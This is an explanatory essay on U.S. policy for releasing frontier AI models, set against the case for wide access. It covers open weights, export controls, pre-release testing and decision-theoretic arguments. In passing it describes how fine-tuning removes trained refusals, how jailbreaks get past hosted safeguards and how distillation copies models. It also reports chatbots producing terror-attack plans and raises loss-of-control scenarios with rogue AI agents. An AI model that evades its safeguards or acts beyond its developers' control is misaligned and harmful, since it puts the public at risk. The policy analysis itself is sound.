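# U.S. worst-case planning for AI model releases and the case for wide access to AI

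## How AI models are released and who in Washington has a say

A company that finishes training a new AI model has to decide who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model for its own staff, sell access over the internet, or publish it so that anyone can download a copy. In the United States, companies have mostly made that decision themselves. Since about 2023, the federal government has taken a growing interest in it, especially for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

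An AI model that is very good at reading and writing computer code can help a firm of three people build software that once needed a whole department, and check that software for security holes. A hacking unit in the military or intelligence service of a state that Washington treats as an adversary can use the same model to look for holes in an American power company's network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs U.S. export controls, described both kinds of use in a press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It wrote that AI was giving "everyday people increased access to tools that previously required specialized skills", and that the same access would help malicious actors with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and mass surveillance.

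People who think first about the power company tend towards worst-case planning, which means basing policy on what the most capable and hostile users could do with a model, even if it is unlikely. Those who think first about the small firm usually speak of democratising AI.

### What democratisation means

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four aims behind AI companies' use of the word "democratising". Democratising use means making AI easy and cheap for many people to use. Democratising development means letting more people build and adapt models; one example is BLOOM, a language model in 46 languages that over a thousand volunteers built in a year. Democratising profits means spreading the money, through taxes or a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in how it is used,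 developed and shared.

The dispute over releases is mostly about who can use and develop AI, but governance matters too, because the public may prefer to keep some systems restricted. On Seger and colleagues' account, restriction would then be the democratic choice, as it is with certain medicines. They suggest that companies which only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" rather than "democratization". It seems to follow that a company does not act democratically just by publishing a model, since nobody else had a vote, and that an agency does not either when it blocks a release through a process the public cannot see. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a paper on planning for the worst users, similarly argues that the experts who test models should inform the decision about how to balance risk and benefit, but democratic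 government should make it.

Seger and colleagues also distinguish having access to an AI system from benefiting from it. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using an AI tool for drug discovery, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. If only a small licensed group ran the tool, everyone could still have the medicines. This works less well for a general-purpose model, because the three-person firm benefits by using the model itself.

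### Weights, safeguards and copies

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights using a great many examples, and afterwards they determine how the model responds to a request. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the file costs almost nothing.

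Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on new examples. A developer might fine-tune a model on legal drafting, or on a language the original training data barely covered. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training from scratch, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office, explained in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Because it changes the weights, it can also undo behavior the original developer trained into the model.

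Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or staff who close suspicious accounts. Somebody who downloads the weights can leave off the outside safeguards and train away the refusals. A user on the developer's servers has to get past both, typically by "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the safeguards fail to catch it. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate. For open weights, the more promising defence may be to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In research they cite, filtering the training data held up against harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

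Distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making one requires only ordinary customer access, so a company can't fully protect a model's abilities by securing its weights. Researchers are still working on ways to tell whether one model was derived from another.

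### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The version below groups the levels by what the developer still controls. "Hosted access" means that people use the model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

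| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | All use | Everything |
| Selected partners, hosted | Chosen firms or testers | Requests and answers, partner by partner | Can update or shut down every instance, or drop a partner |
| Public hosted access, by app or API | Anyone with an account | Requests and answers, at a scale that requires automatic screening | Can fix the model for everyone at once, or close accounts |
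| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers who adapt the model through the API | The above, plus the examples that customers train on | Can refuse a training job or delete the adapted model |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Only what users choose to publish | Can offer a new version, but cannot recall the old one |
| Open weights with data and code | The same people, who can also study and repeat the training | Only what users choose to publish | The same as for open weights |

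Developers can move along this scale in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes starting with a few selected deployers on a hosted interface, where the developer can repair or retire every instance with little disruption if a problem turns up. The wait before wider release has to be long enough to learn how the model behaves in use and affects people. NTIA cites an estimate that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

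The step from hosted access to open weights is the most important one, because nobody can reverse it. Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites that distribute models, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this holds back many casual misusers. A determined user will still find another copy. Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Flaws are also hard to fix after release, because a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

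Sharing the weights with only a limited group may not keep them from spreading either. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers case by case. Seger and colleagues note that the weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network within a week. Weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, who include some hostile services.

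Users can run open-weight models on their own machines, which is a large part of the models' appeal but also makes them hard to police. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to an outside company, and a hostile intelligence service can use one without outsiders seeing what it does. Licences can forbid misuse, but NTIA concedes that they can be hard to enforce, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to respect them.

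### The agencies

The White House sets direction through executive orders and national security memoranda, and its budget office reviews major regulations before agencies issue them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is also in the Commerce Department and tests AI models in cooperation with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows first-hand what a skilled attacker needs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other essential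 services defend themselves.

Of the four agencies, only BIS has an obvious legal power to restrict what a developer does with a model, and that power applies to exports.

### Policy from 2024 to early 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA, a Commerce agency, took 332 public comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted "at this time", watch for specific dangers, and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

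NTIA judged releases by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A danger counted only if it was greater than the danger from similar models with closed weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe open model does not justify publishing another that is equally unsafe. Bengio and colleagues add that a series of releases can each carry a small, acceptable increase in risk and together increase it a great deal.

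For each danger, NTIA wanted the government to keep a set of warning signs, a threshold for each, and a response ready for when a model crossed one. The plan relied on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If the government takes longer than that to notice a danger, debate it and act, monitoring only records what has already happened. NTIA warned that the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the models were released. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models.

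The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies willing to have their models tested. The institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It was to look for abilities that could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or let a model carry out malicious actions on its own. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy took on nuclear risks, and CISA kept its existing job of applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

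All of this testing was voluntary. If the institute concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, it was to tell the developer and pass on recommendations. Two months later, Zelikow and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the government planned the broad investment that serious threat evaluation would need.

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a binding rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt largely with advanced chips, but it also placed model weights under export control for the first time. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a rough measure of capability. Companies could not send such weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. In most other countries, according to the law firm Jenner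 & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could store them, under strict security.

BIS exempted all open weights, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computing had gone into it. This makes sense, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can download something better for free. Oddly, though, an American company could not ship its best model's weights to a server in Beijing but could post them online for the whole world, Beijing included. Each strong open release, from any country, also raised the level at which the control began.

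Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The dispute had been mainly about chips. In April, for example, seven Republican senators wrote that the limits would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. The reversal is therefore weak evidence of what the new administration thought about controlling model weights.

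The rescission was also less final than it sounded. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that the department had only "initiated" it, and a press release does not by itself remove a regulation. Pillsbury, another law firm, says companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take, and reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release counted as a rule. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule linked to its plan to rescind parts of the framework. It withdrew that rule in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). At that point, the control on weights appears to have remained a regulation that nobody was enforcing.

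The Trump administration set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It favoured open models, saying that start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier and that businesses with sensitive data could run them in-house. It wanted American open models to become a standard abroad, and asked NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. Developers could still decide whether to publish weights. The administration also gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

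The administration did not settle what should happen if CAISI found a dangerous ability in a model whose developer was about to publish the weights. In early 2026, no federal rule required the developer to ask for a test or wait for the result. Later that year, the administration issued Executive Order 14409, on government review of the strongest models, and an export-control letter that forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

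## The case for planning around the worst use

In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues argued that developers should not publish a frontier model's weights until an independent party had evaluated the model. All four knew the subject from senior positions. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat, had directed three national commissions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had led White House work on technology and national security.

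### Product safety and defence

Most people who talked about "AI safety" in 2024 meant checking private companies' products. Zelikow and colleagues thought this was necessary but too narrow. They wanted the United States and its allies to also prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with the most advanced models.

Product safety evaluators start with a model that a company means to sell. They ask how customers will use and misuse it, how well its guardrails hold, and whether the company can manage the remaining danger. Defence planning starts instead with what an enemy might do. A foreign military might train a model on its own intelligence files or sensor data for a purpose that no company is pursuing, and even a perfect check of every American product would not reveal it. Companies have little reason to look for such uses because the work is unlikely to make money, and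 they don't have the classified information it requires.

The same experts and computers would serve for much of both jobs, but defence also involves building dangerous models, which a product tester would normally avoid. Zelikow and colleagues expect allied governments to need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle and sometimes create dangerous pathogens inside high-security laboratories. Building such a model would show what countermeasures have to stop, and would show intelligence officers how to spot another country building one.

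According to the essay, the U.S. government should be responsible for judging two kinds of threat. One is the worst people and governments using the best possible models, including models unlike anything private companies make. The other is loss of control, in which a highly capable model pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. Zelikow and colleagues take no position on how soon that could happen, and none of their reasons for caution about open weights depends on it.

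A few months later, Schmidt divided the threats differently in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which separates rival states from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. He and his coauthors would deter a rival state from seizing AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. They propose keeping dangerous capabilities out of rogue actors' reach, and they think open weights make that harder. The distinction matters for releases because a large state that cannot get an American model can train its own, while a terrorist group usually can't.

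Zelikow and colleagues argue for planning around the worst user, rather than forecasting what most users will do, because forecasts of new technology have a poor record. Even the people who built the first computers expected them to have very limited uses. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a more recent example. Computers' accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, it would have reached the level of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, in the 2070s, about half a century later than it actually did.

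Generous and colleagues add that an attacker can now make many attempts at a hard problem with little effort, such as finding a way to break a code. If answers are also easy to check, one success in ten thousand is enough. They see no way to know what such a search would find without running one, which is another reason for defence research. However, they report that as of November 2025 AI did not appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of the country.

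### The presumption against release

Zelikow and colleagues propose a presumption against releasing the weights of frontier models without independent evaluation. The presumption does not apply to smaller models, and a developer can overcome it by letting someone outside the company test the model. The government does not have to repeat every company test, but it must be able to judge their quality.

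They give six reasons.

1. Rival militaries use American open models, as the Chinese army has used Meta's Llama. That is evidence of demand, but not of marginal risk.

2. Nobody can monitor an open model for misuse. Companies that run large online platforms employ people to track attackers and publish what they learn, as Google's Threat Analysis Group does. When an attacker moves to a downloaded model, defenders lose that information.

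3. Users can remove the guardrails, in some cases within minutes. Guardrails on hosted models are hardly secure either. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that those on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans. The stronger argument for hosting is that the provider has a chance to notice.

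4. Users can add dangerous knowledge. Somebody could fine-tune an open model on virology papers, for example, and so make it a better tutor for building a biological weapon. A test of the model as its developer shipped it would miss this.

5. Release is irreversible. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want more realistic tests before release, including tests of versions without guardrails.

6. An open model may have a "capability overhang", meaning abilities that nobody has yet brought out. Their example is o1, an OpenAI model that became much better at reasoning through further training and more computing time per answer. Anyone who holds a model's weights can try similar improvements long after the evaluators have finished.

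Irreversibility is the most important argument because it makes each of the other problems permanent. The argument from capability overhang also raises a difficulty for the proposal. If a model can become more dangerous after its evaluation, passing the evaluation is weaker evidence that the model will remain safe. Evaluators can allow a margin for later improvements, but they would have to guess how large to make it.

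The less testing the government can do, the more restrictive the proposal becomes. A rule against releasing untested models becomes a ban if there is nobody to test them, and causes long delays if there are too few people. Zelikow and colleagues themselves describe almost all of the government AI safety institutes of 2024 as poorly funded and in their infancy.

### Direct and indirect threats

Zelikow and colleagues call misuse a direct threat, in which somebody uses a model to help make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or to break into computers. They note that criminals were already offering altered versions of Llama 2 on the dark web for writing malicious code.

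A release can also pose an indirect threat by helping a rival's own AI programme. A Chinese laboratory that can study and build on a strong American model may reach the frontier sooner and more cheaply. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow such laboratories down, and open weights could undo part of the effect. Zelikow and colleagues suspect that this does not worry the companies much, since they make their money mainly in free societies.

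The two threats require different evidence. Testers can ask a model to help with a cyberattack and see how far it gets, but no such test will show how many months a foreign laboratory would save by having the weights. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still be very useful to a rival because it is a good model. Taken alone, the indirect threat therefore counts against nearly every strong open release, regardless of test results, and developers have no obvious way to address it.

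The essay also gives some reasons to discount the indirect threat. Its opening pages suggest that the best open-weight model might already be Chinese, in which case an American release would help Chinese laboratories less. Zelikow and colleagues also conclude that limits on open weights make sense only if companies with closed models improve their security, because adversaries might steal those models' weights.

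### Weighing the benefits

Planning around the worst use does not mean demanding zero risk. Zelikow and colleagues point out that steam engines, railways, cars and aircraft all killed many people, yet modern life depends on them. They therefore think evaluators should set out a model's social benefits alongside its risks before democratic government decides how to balance the two.

Even without a new licensing law, the evaluators' findings would put legal pressure on developers. American courts already weigh a product's risks against its usefulness when they decide whether its maker is liable for harm. If a government institute announced that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed any likely use, a developer that released it anyway could face claims large enough to bankrupt it. This would work only against companies that American or allied courts can reach.

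Zelikow and colleagues don't expect to keep dangerous abilities from everyone. They write that their measures "can mitigate proliferation, not prevent it", and they want governments to plan for the possibility that restriction fails altogether. Generous and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that preventing access to what AI can teach "seems impossible at the moment", partly because the U.S. government cannot control what other countries release.

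### Crises that leaders do not choose

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Chorev and Predd (2025) give a different argument for worst-case planning, based on how presidents spend their time. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad, but then the September 11 attacks happened. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when revolutions broke out across the Arab world. Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so he could focus on China, but Russia invaded Ukraine.

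In each case, Chorev and Predd say, officials could see many of the forces at work but mostly failed to plan for the hardest form events might take, so they had to improvise. Chorev and Predd expect leaders to face even greater disruption from AI, perhaps within a single presidential term. A leader can want a plan for a disaster without believing it is likely. Chorev and Predd add that some measures that look unnecessary today will seem obvious afterwards.

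Predd also helped to run exercises that rehearsed such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game in which players took the parts of senior national security officials. A massive cyberattack hit the United States, and at first nobody could tell who was behind it. The players favoured different responses, some of them incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused the attack. Many concluded that they would have needed, before the attack, people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, secure backups for power and water systems, and a written plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

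A game like this shows what informed people look for in a crisis and can't find, though not how likely the crisis is, since its designers chose the scenario. Most of what the players wanted would be useful whoever attacked, as would some later proposals, such as the AI threat fusion center that Hersman (2026) called for in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments "no regret" if they benefit society whether or not a new risk appears.

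This kind of planning does little to settle whether to release a given model. A government could accept Chorev and Predd's argument, buy the backup systems, write the plan, and still let developers publish their weights. The case for holding models back needs the further claim that governments should make choices that avoid the worst outcome, as well as prepare for it.

### Three ways to decide

Decision theorists have studied that step in detail. Suppose a company has finished a frontier model and there are three choices: release the weights now, test first and then decide, or withhold the model. Conditions are bad if a hostile service can do grave harm with the model, and good if none can. The payoffs in the following table are made up only to show how the rules work, and their units are arbitrary.

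| Choice | Payoff in good conditions | Payoff in bad conditions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −400 | 360 |
| Test first | 90 | −60 | 20 |
| Withhold | 10 | −40 | 90 |

Testing loses 10 points to delay if the model turns out to be harmless. In bad conditions the loss is still 60, because tests miss things. Withholding the model gives up most of the benefit, and the loss in bad conditions is still 40, since a hostile service may find another model while defenders go without this one.

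Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −400, −60 and −40, so maximin favours withholding. The rule uses no probabilities and gives no weight to outcomes in good conditions, so someone who follows it acts as if certain that conditions are bad.

Minimax regret picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one in hindsight. In good conditions the best choice is to release, for 100, so testing first falls short by 10 and withholding by 90. In bad conditions the best choice is to withhold, at −40, so testing first falls short by 20 and releasing by 360. Testing first has the smallest maximum regret, at 20, so this rule favours it. The rule needs no probabilities either, but it counts missed benefits and suffered harms equally. Its result also depends on which options are on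 the list, since each option's regret is measured against the best of them.

Calculating expected value requires a probability. If *p* is the chance of bad conditions, the expected payoffs are 100 − 500*p* for release, 90 − 150*p* for testing first, and 10 − 50*p* for withholding. Release is best when *p* is below about 2.9%, testing first is best from there to 80%, and withholding is best above 80%.

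| Chance of bad conditions | Release now | Test first | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 88.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 50 | 75 | 5 |
| 50% | −150 | 15 | −15 |
| 90% | −350 | −45 | −35 |

This rule assumes that someone can supply the probability. It also assumes that losses and gains can be measured on the same scale, so that a loss of 400 is exactly four times as bad as a gain of 100 is good. An official who thinks that no number of useful products could make up for a ruined power grid would reject the second assumption.

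Officials can sometimes choose a policy knowing only a rough range for a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it "bounded uncertainty" when regulators know the limits of a probability but nothing about where it lies between them. If officials knew only that the chance of bad conditions was between 5% and 60%, testing first would be best across the whole range. A range of 1% to 5% would not settle the choice, so they would have to find out more or argue about it.

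The result also depends on how good the tests are. Suppose they catch so little that testing first leaves a loss of 300 in bad conditions instead of 60. Testing is then the best choice only when the chance of bad conditions is between about 9% and 24%. Releasing is better below that range, and withholding is better above it. If hostile services could easily get a similar model elsewhere, the losses from testing and withholding would both move towards 400, so either would help less.

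### The objection to worst-case reasoning

Security experts have long complained about this style of thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Schneier (2010) recalled a conference moderator asking a panel of cybersecurity leaders for their nightmare scenarios. Schneier's own was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He argued that such talk covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis, unfairly requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible, and rewards ignorance, because people can imagine more when they know less.

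He also thought that worst-case thinking could support any position or its opposite. If a country builds a nuclear power plant, the plant could melt down. If it doesn't, it could run short of electricity and slide into chaos. The same applies to AI models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a hostile intelligence service may use them to attack a water system. If the developer withholds them, the engineers who run the water system may fail to find the vulnerability that the service was going to exploit anyway.

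A well-known example of worst-case planning comes from American security policy. According to Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), Vice President Dick Cheney considered the possibility in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1% chance, he apparently said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Under the fictional payoffs, at a true probability of 1%, release is worth 95 and withholding 9.5. A government that treats that 1% as a certainty withholds the model and gives up 85.5 points of expected value.

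Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has made the objection more formally. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he observed that most decisions carry risks on all sides, so a government that tried to take precautions against all of them could take no step, "including no step at all". In *Maximin* (2020), he concluded that maximin is generally a poor rule for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. His 2024 article adds that a society that spends whatever it takes to remove one potential catastrophe may have nothing left for harms that are less terrible and nearly certain.

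Part of this objection is to misuse of the rule. Maximin compares the worst outcomes of every option, including restriction, but in Schneier's examples each side describes the worst outcome of only one option. Comparing them all can change the answer. In the table, withholding wins by only 20 points. If the water engineers' lack of the tool raised the loss from withholding from 40 to 70, maximin would favour testing first. Schneier's complaint still holds here, because the result depends heavily on a number that somebody has to imagine.

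Sunstein accepts maximin in some cases, and he discusses conditions for its use that come from the philosopher John Rawls and from Stephen Gardiner, who adapted Rawls's argument to environmental risks. Maximin is reasonable when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is one that people can hardly accept, and they care little about the gains they give up. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, not merely conceivable.

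Credibility is probably the easiest condition to meet. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein says that removing AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety.

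In the fictional payoffs, moving from immediate release to testing first gives up 10 points in good conditions and saves 340 in bad ones. That comes close to what Rawls had in mind, a small sacrifice to avoid something terrible. Moving from testing to withholding gives up another 80 points and saves only 20. These payoffs suggest that the argument for precaution is strong for testing, which Zelikow and colleagues' presumption calls for, and weak for permanent refusal, at least while the tests work reasonably well.

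### Irreversibility and deep uncertainty

Defenders of worst-case planning also argue that a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. A developer that waits can still release the model next month, but it can't take back weights it has published. If officials expect to learn something useful in the meantime, waiting has a value of its own because it keeps both choices open. Schneier's pairs of nightmares leave this out. The argument also addresses his complaint about the burden of proof, since the presumption only requires a developer to let somebody examine the model before an irreversible release, not to prove that disaster is impossible.

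The other reply is that Schneier wanted officials to work out what is likely to go wrong, but the probabilities this requires may not exist. His advice is good for air travel, which has decades of records, but there are no such records for a kind of model that did not exist a year ago. Sunstein thinks such pure uncertainty is rare in regulation but does occur, and he includes AI among the possible cases. Where the danger is a catastrophe of unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he finds it reasonable to take strong protective measures, even if that means too many precautions.

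Deep uncertainty can also weigh against caution, because the benefits of a new model are hard to predict too. *Maximin* warns that "miracles" may be a mirror image of worst-case scenarios. An analyst who underestimated AlphaFold, for example, missed a gain for medicine. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, makes a milder objection. It accepts some safety restrictions but argues that they should address "specific measurable risks" and not hypothetical ones. Testing before release partly meets this demand, since it is an attempt to measure risks, but someone still has to decide what to do about the dangers that the tests could not measure.

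Officials can take a middle course between planning for the most likely future and planning for the worst. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised by the Mexican university UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan around a base case and then check how each policy would hold up in more dangerous cases. For a model release, officials would start from what most users will do, then ask whether the decision would still be tolerable if those users included a hostile intelligence service.

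Irreversibility is the better of the two replies, but it applies fully only to open weights. A company can shut off a hosted model if something goes wrong, although it can't undo harm already done or recover distilled copies. The argument therefore supports keeping weights private more than it supports withholding hosted access. Delaying a release can also cause irreversible harm. For example, a hospital could permanently lose its records in an attack that the delayed model would have prevented.

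## The case for wide access

The case for wide access covers hosted models as well as open weights, though its best-known advocates have mostly written about open weights. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* to accompany Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model. He wrote that organisations needed to adapt models with their own data, keep that data private, avoid depending on one supplier and pay less. He estimated that running Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. He also doubted that secrecy would keep American models from China, because a spy could carry one out on a thumb drive.

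Meta makes its money from advertising, so it gave up little by publishing a model. Its commitment to open release later weakened. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Zuckerberg wanted to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", and over the next year Meta mixed open releases with proprietary ones. In August 2026, Zuckerberg published a new 6,500-word essay in favour of wide access. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

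The broadest current statement of the case for wide access is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026. Its first signers were 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. At the time, U.S. officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models because the Beijing company Moonshot AI had just announced one, Kimi K3, that came close to the best American models. The signers don't mention China, but they warn against "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas. Microsoft, which hosts a copy, counted more than 270 signers by August 3, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

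Many of the signers would profit from open weights. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, while some of the biggest buyers of its chips for closed models are trying to depend on it less. Replit, a software company, builds its products on other companies' models and would like those models to be cheaper. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but it may fear letting the government decide which models companies can offer.

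Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with open ones, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that he had never favoured banning open weights. He agreed with the signers that open weights expand access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses, but he disagreed with them about safety.

### Gains to individuals and small firms

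The signers write that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an open-weight model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. For individuals, the hope is that someone with little training can do work that used to require a specialist.

Field studies support part of the case for wide access. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with the assistant and two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months of experience.

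*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Developers who had an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and again the less experienced gained more. The estimate is imprecise, and Microsoft, which sells the assistant, employed some of the researchers.

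These were all employees of sizeable companies, and the evidence for small firms is less encouraging. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got an AI adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to results. Results improved by about 15% for owners who had been doing well but fell by about 8% for those who had been doing badly, apparently because the latter asked it about harder problems.

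All three studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so the effects may be different now. The studies are good evidence for letting many people use AI, but they don't show that anyone needs to publish weights, because they all used closed models hosted by others.

The evidence on open weights is mostly about cost. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Open models there cost about 84% less per token (a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word) than closed ones. They scored about 10% lower on standard tests, but new open models typically caught up within three to six months. Even so, customers used closed models for 80% of their tokens.

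Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which an open model was cheaper than the closed one a customer had chosen and performed better on tests. They calculated what customers would have saved by switching and scaled the result up to the whole market, with a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion for 2025. Customers passed up this saving, presumably in part because they cared about qualities the tests don't measure, such as reliability. Nagle and Yue also calculated the effect of switching existing users of open models to closed ones, and put the value that open models were already providing at only $350 million to $1.23 billion. Both figures are rough because they are extrapolated from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, one of the letter's signers.

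Customers have since moved towards open models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) estimates that closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in July. Use of those closed models still nearly tripled because total traffic grew so fast. The savings vary a good deal by model, as Taboga's figures for mid-2026 show.

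| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running one standard set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

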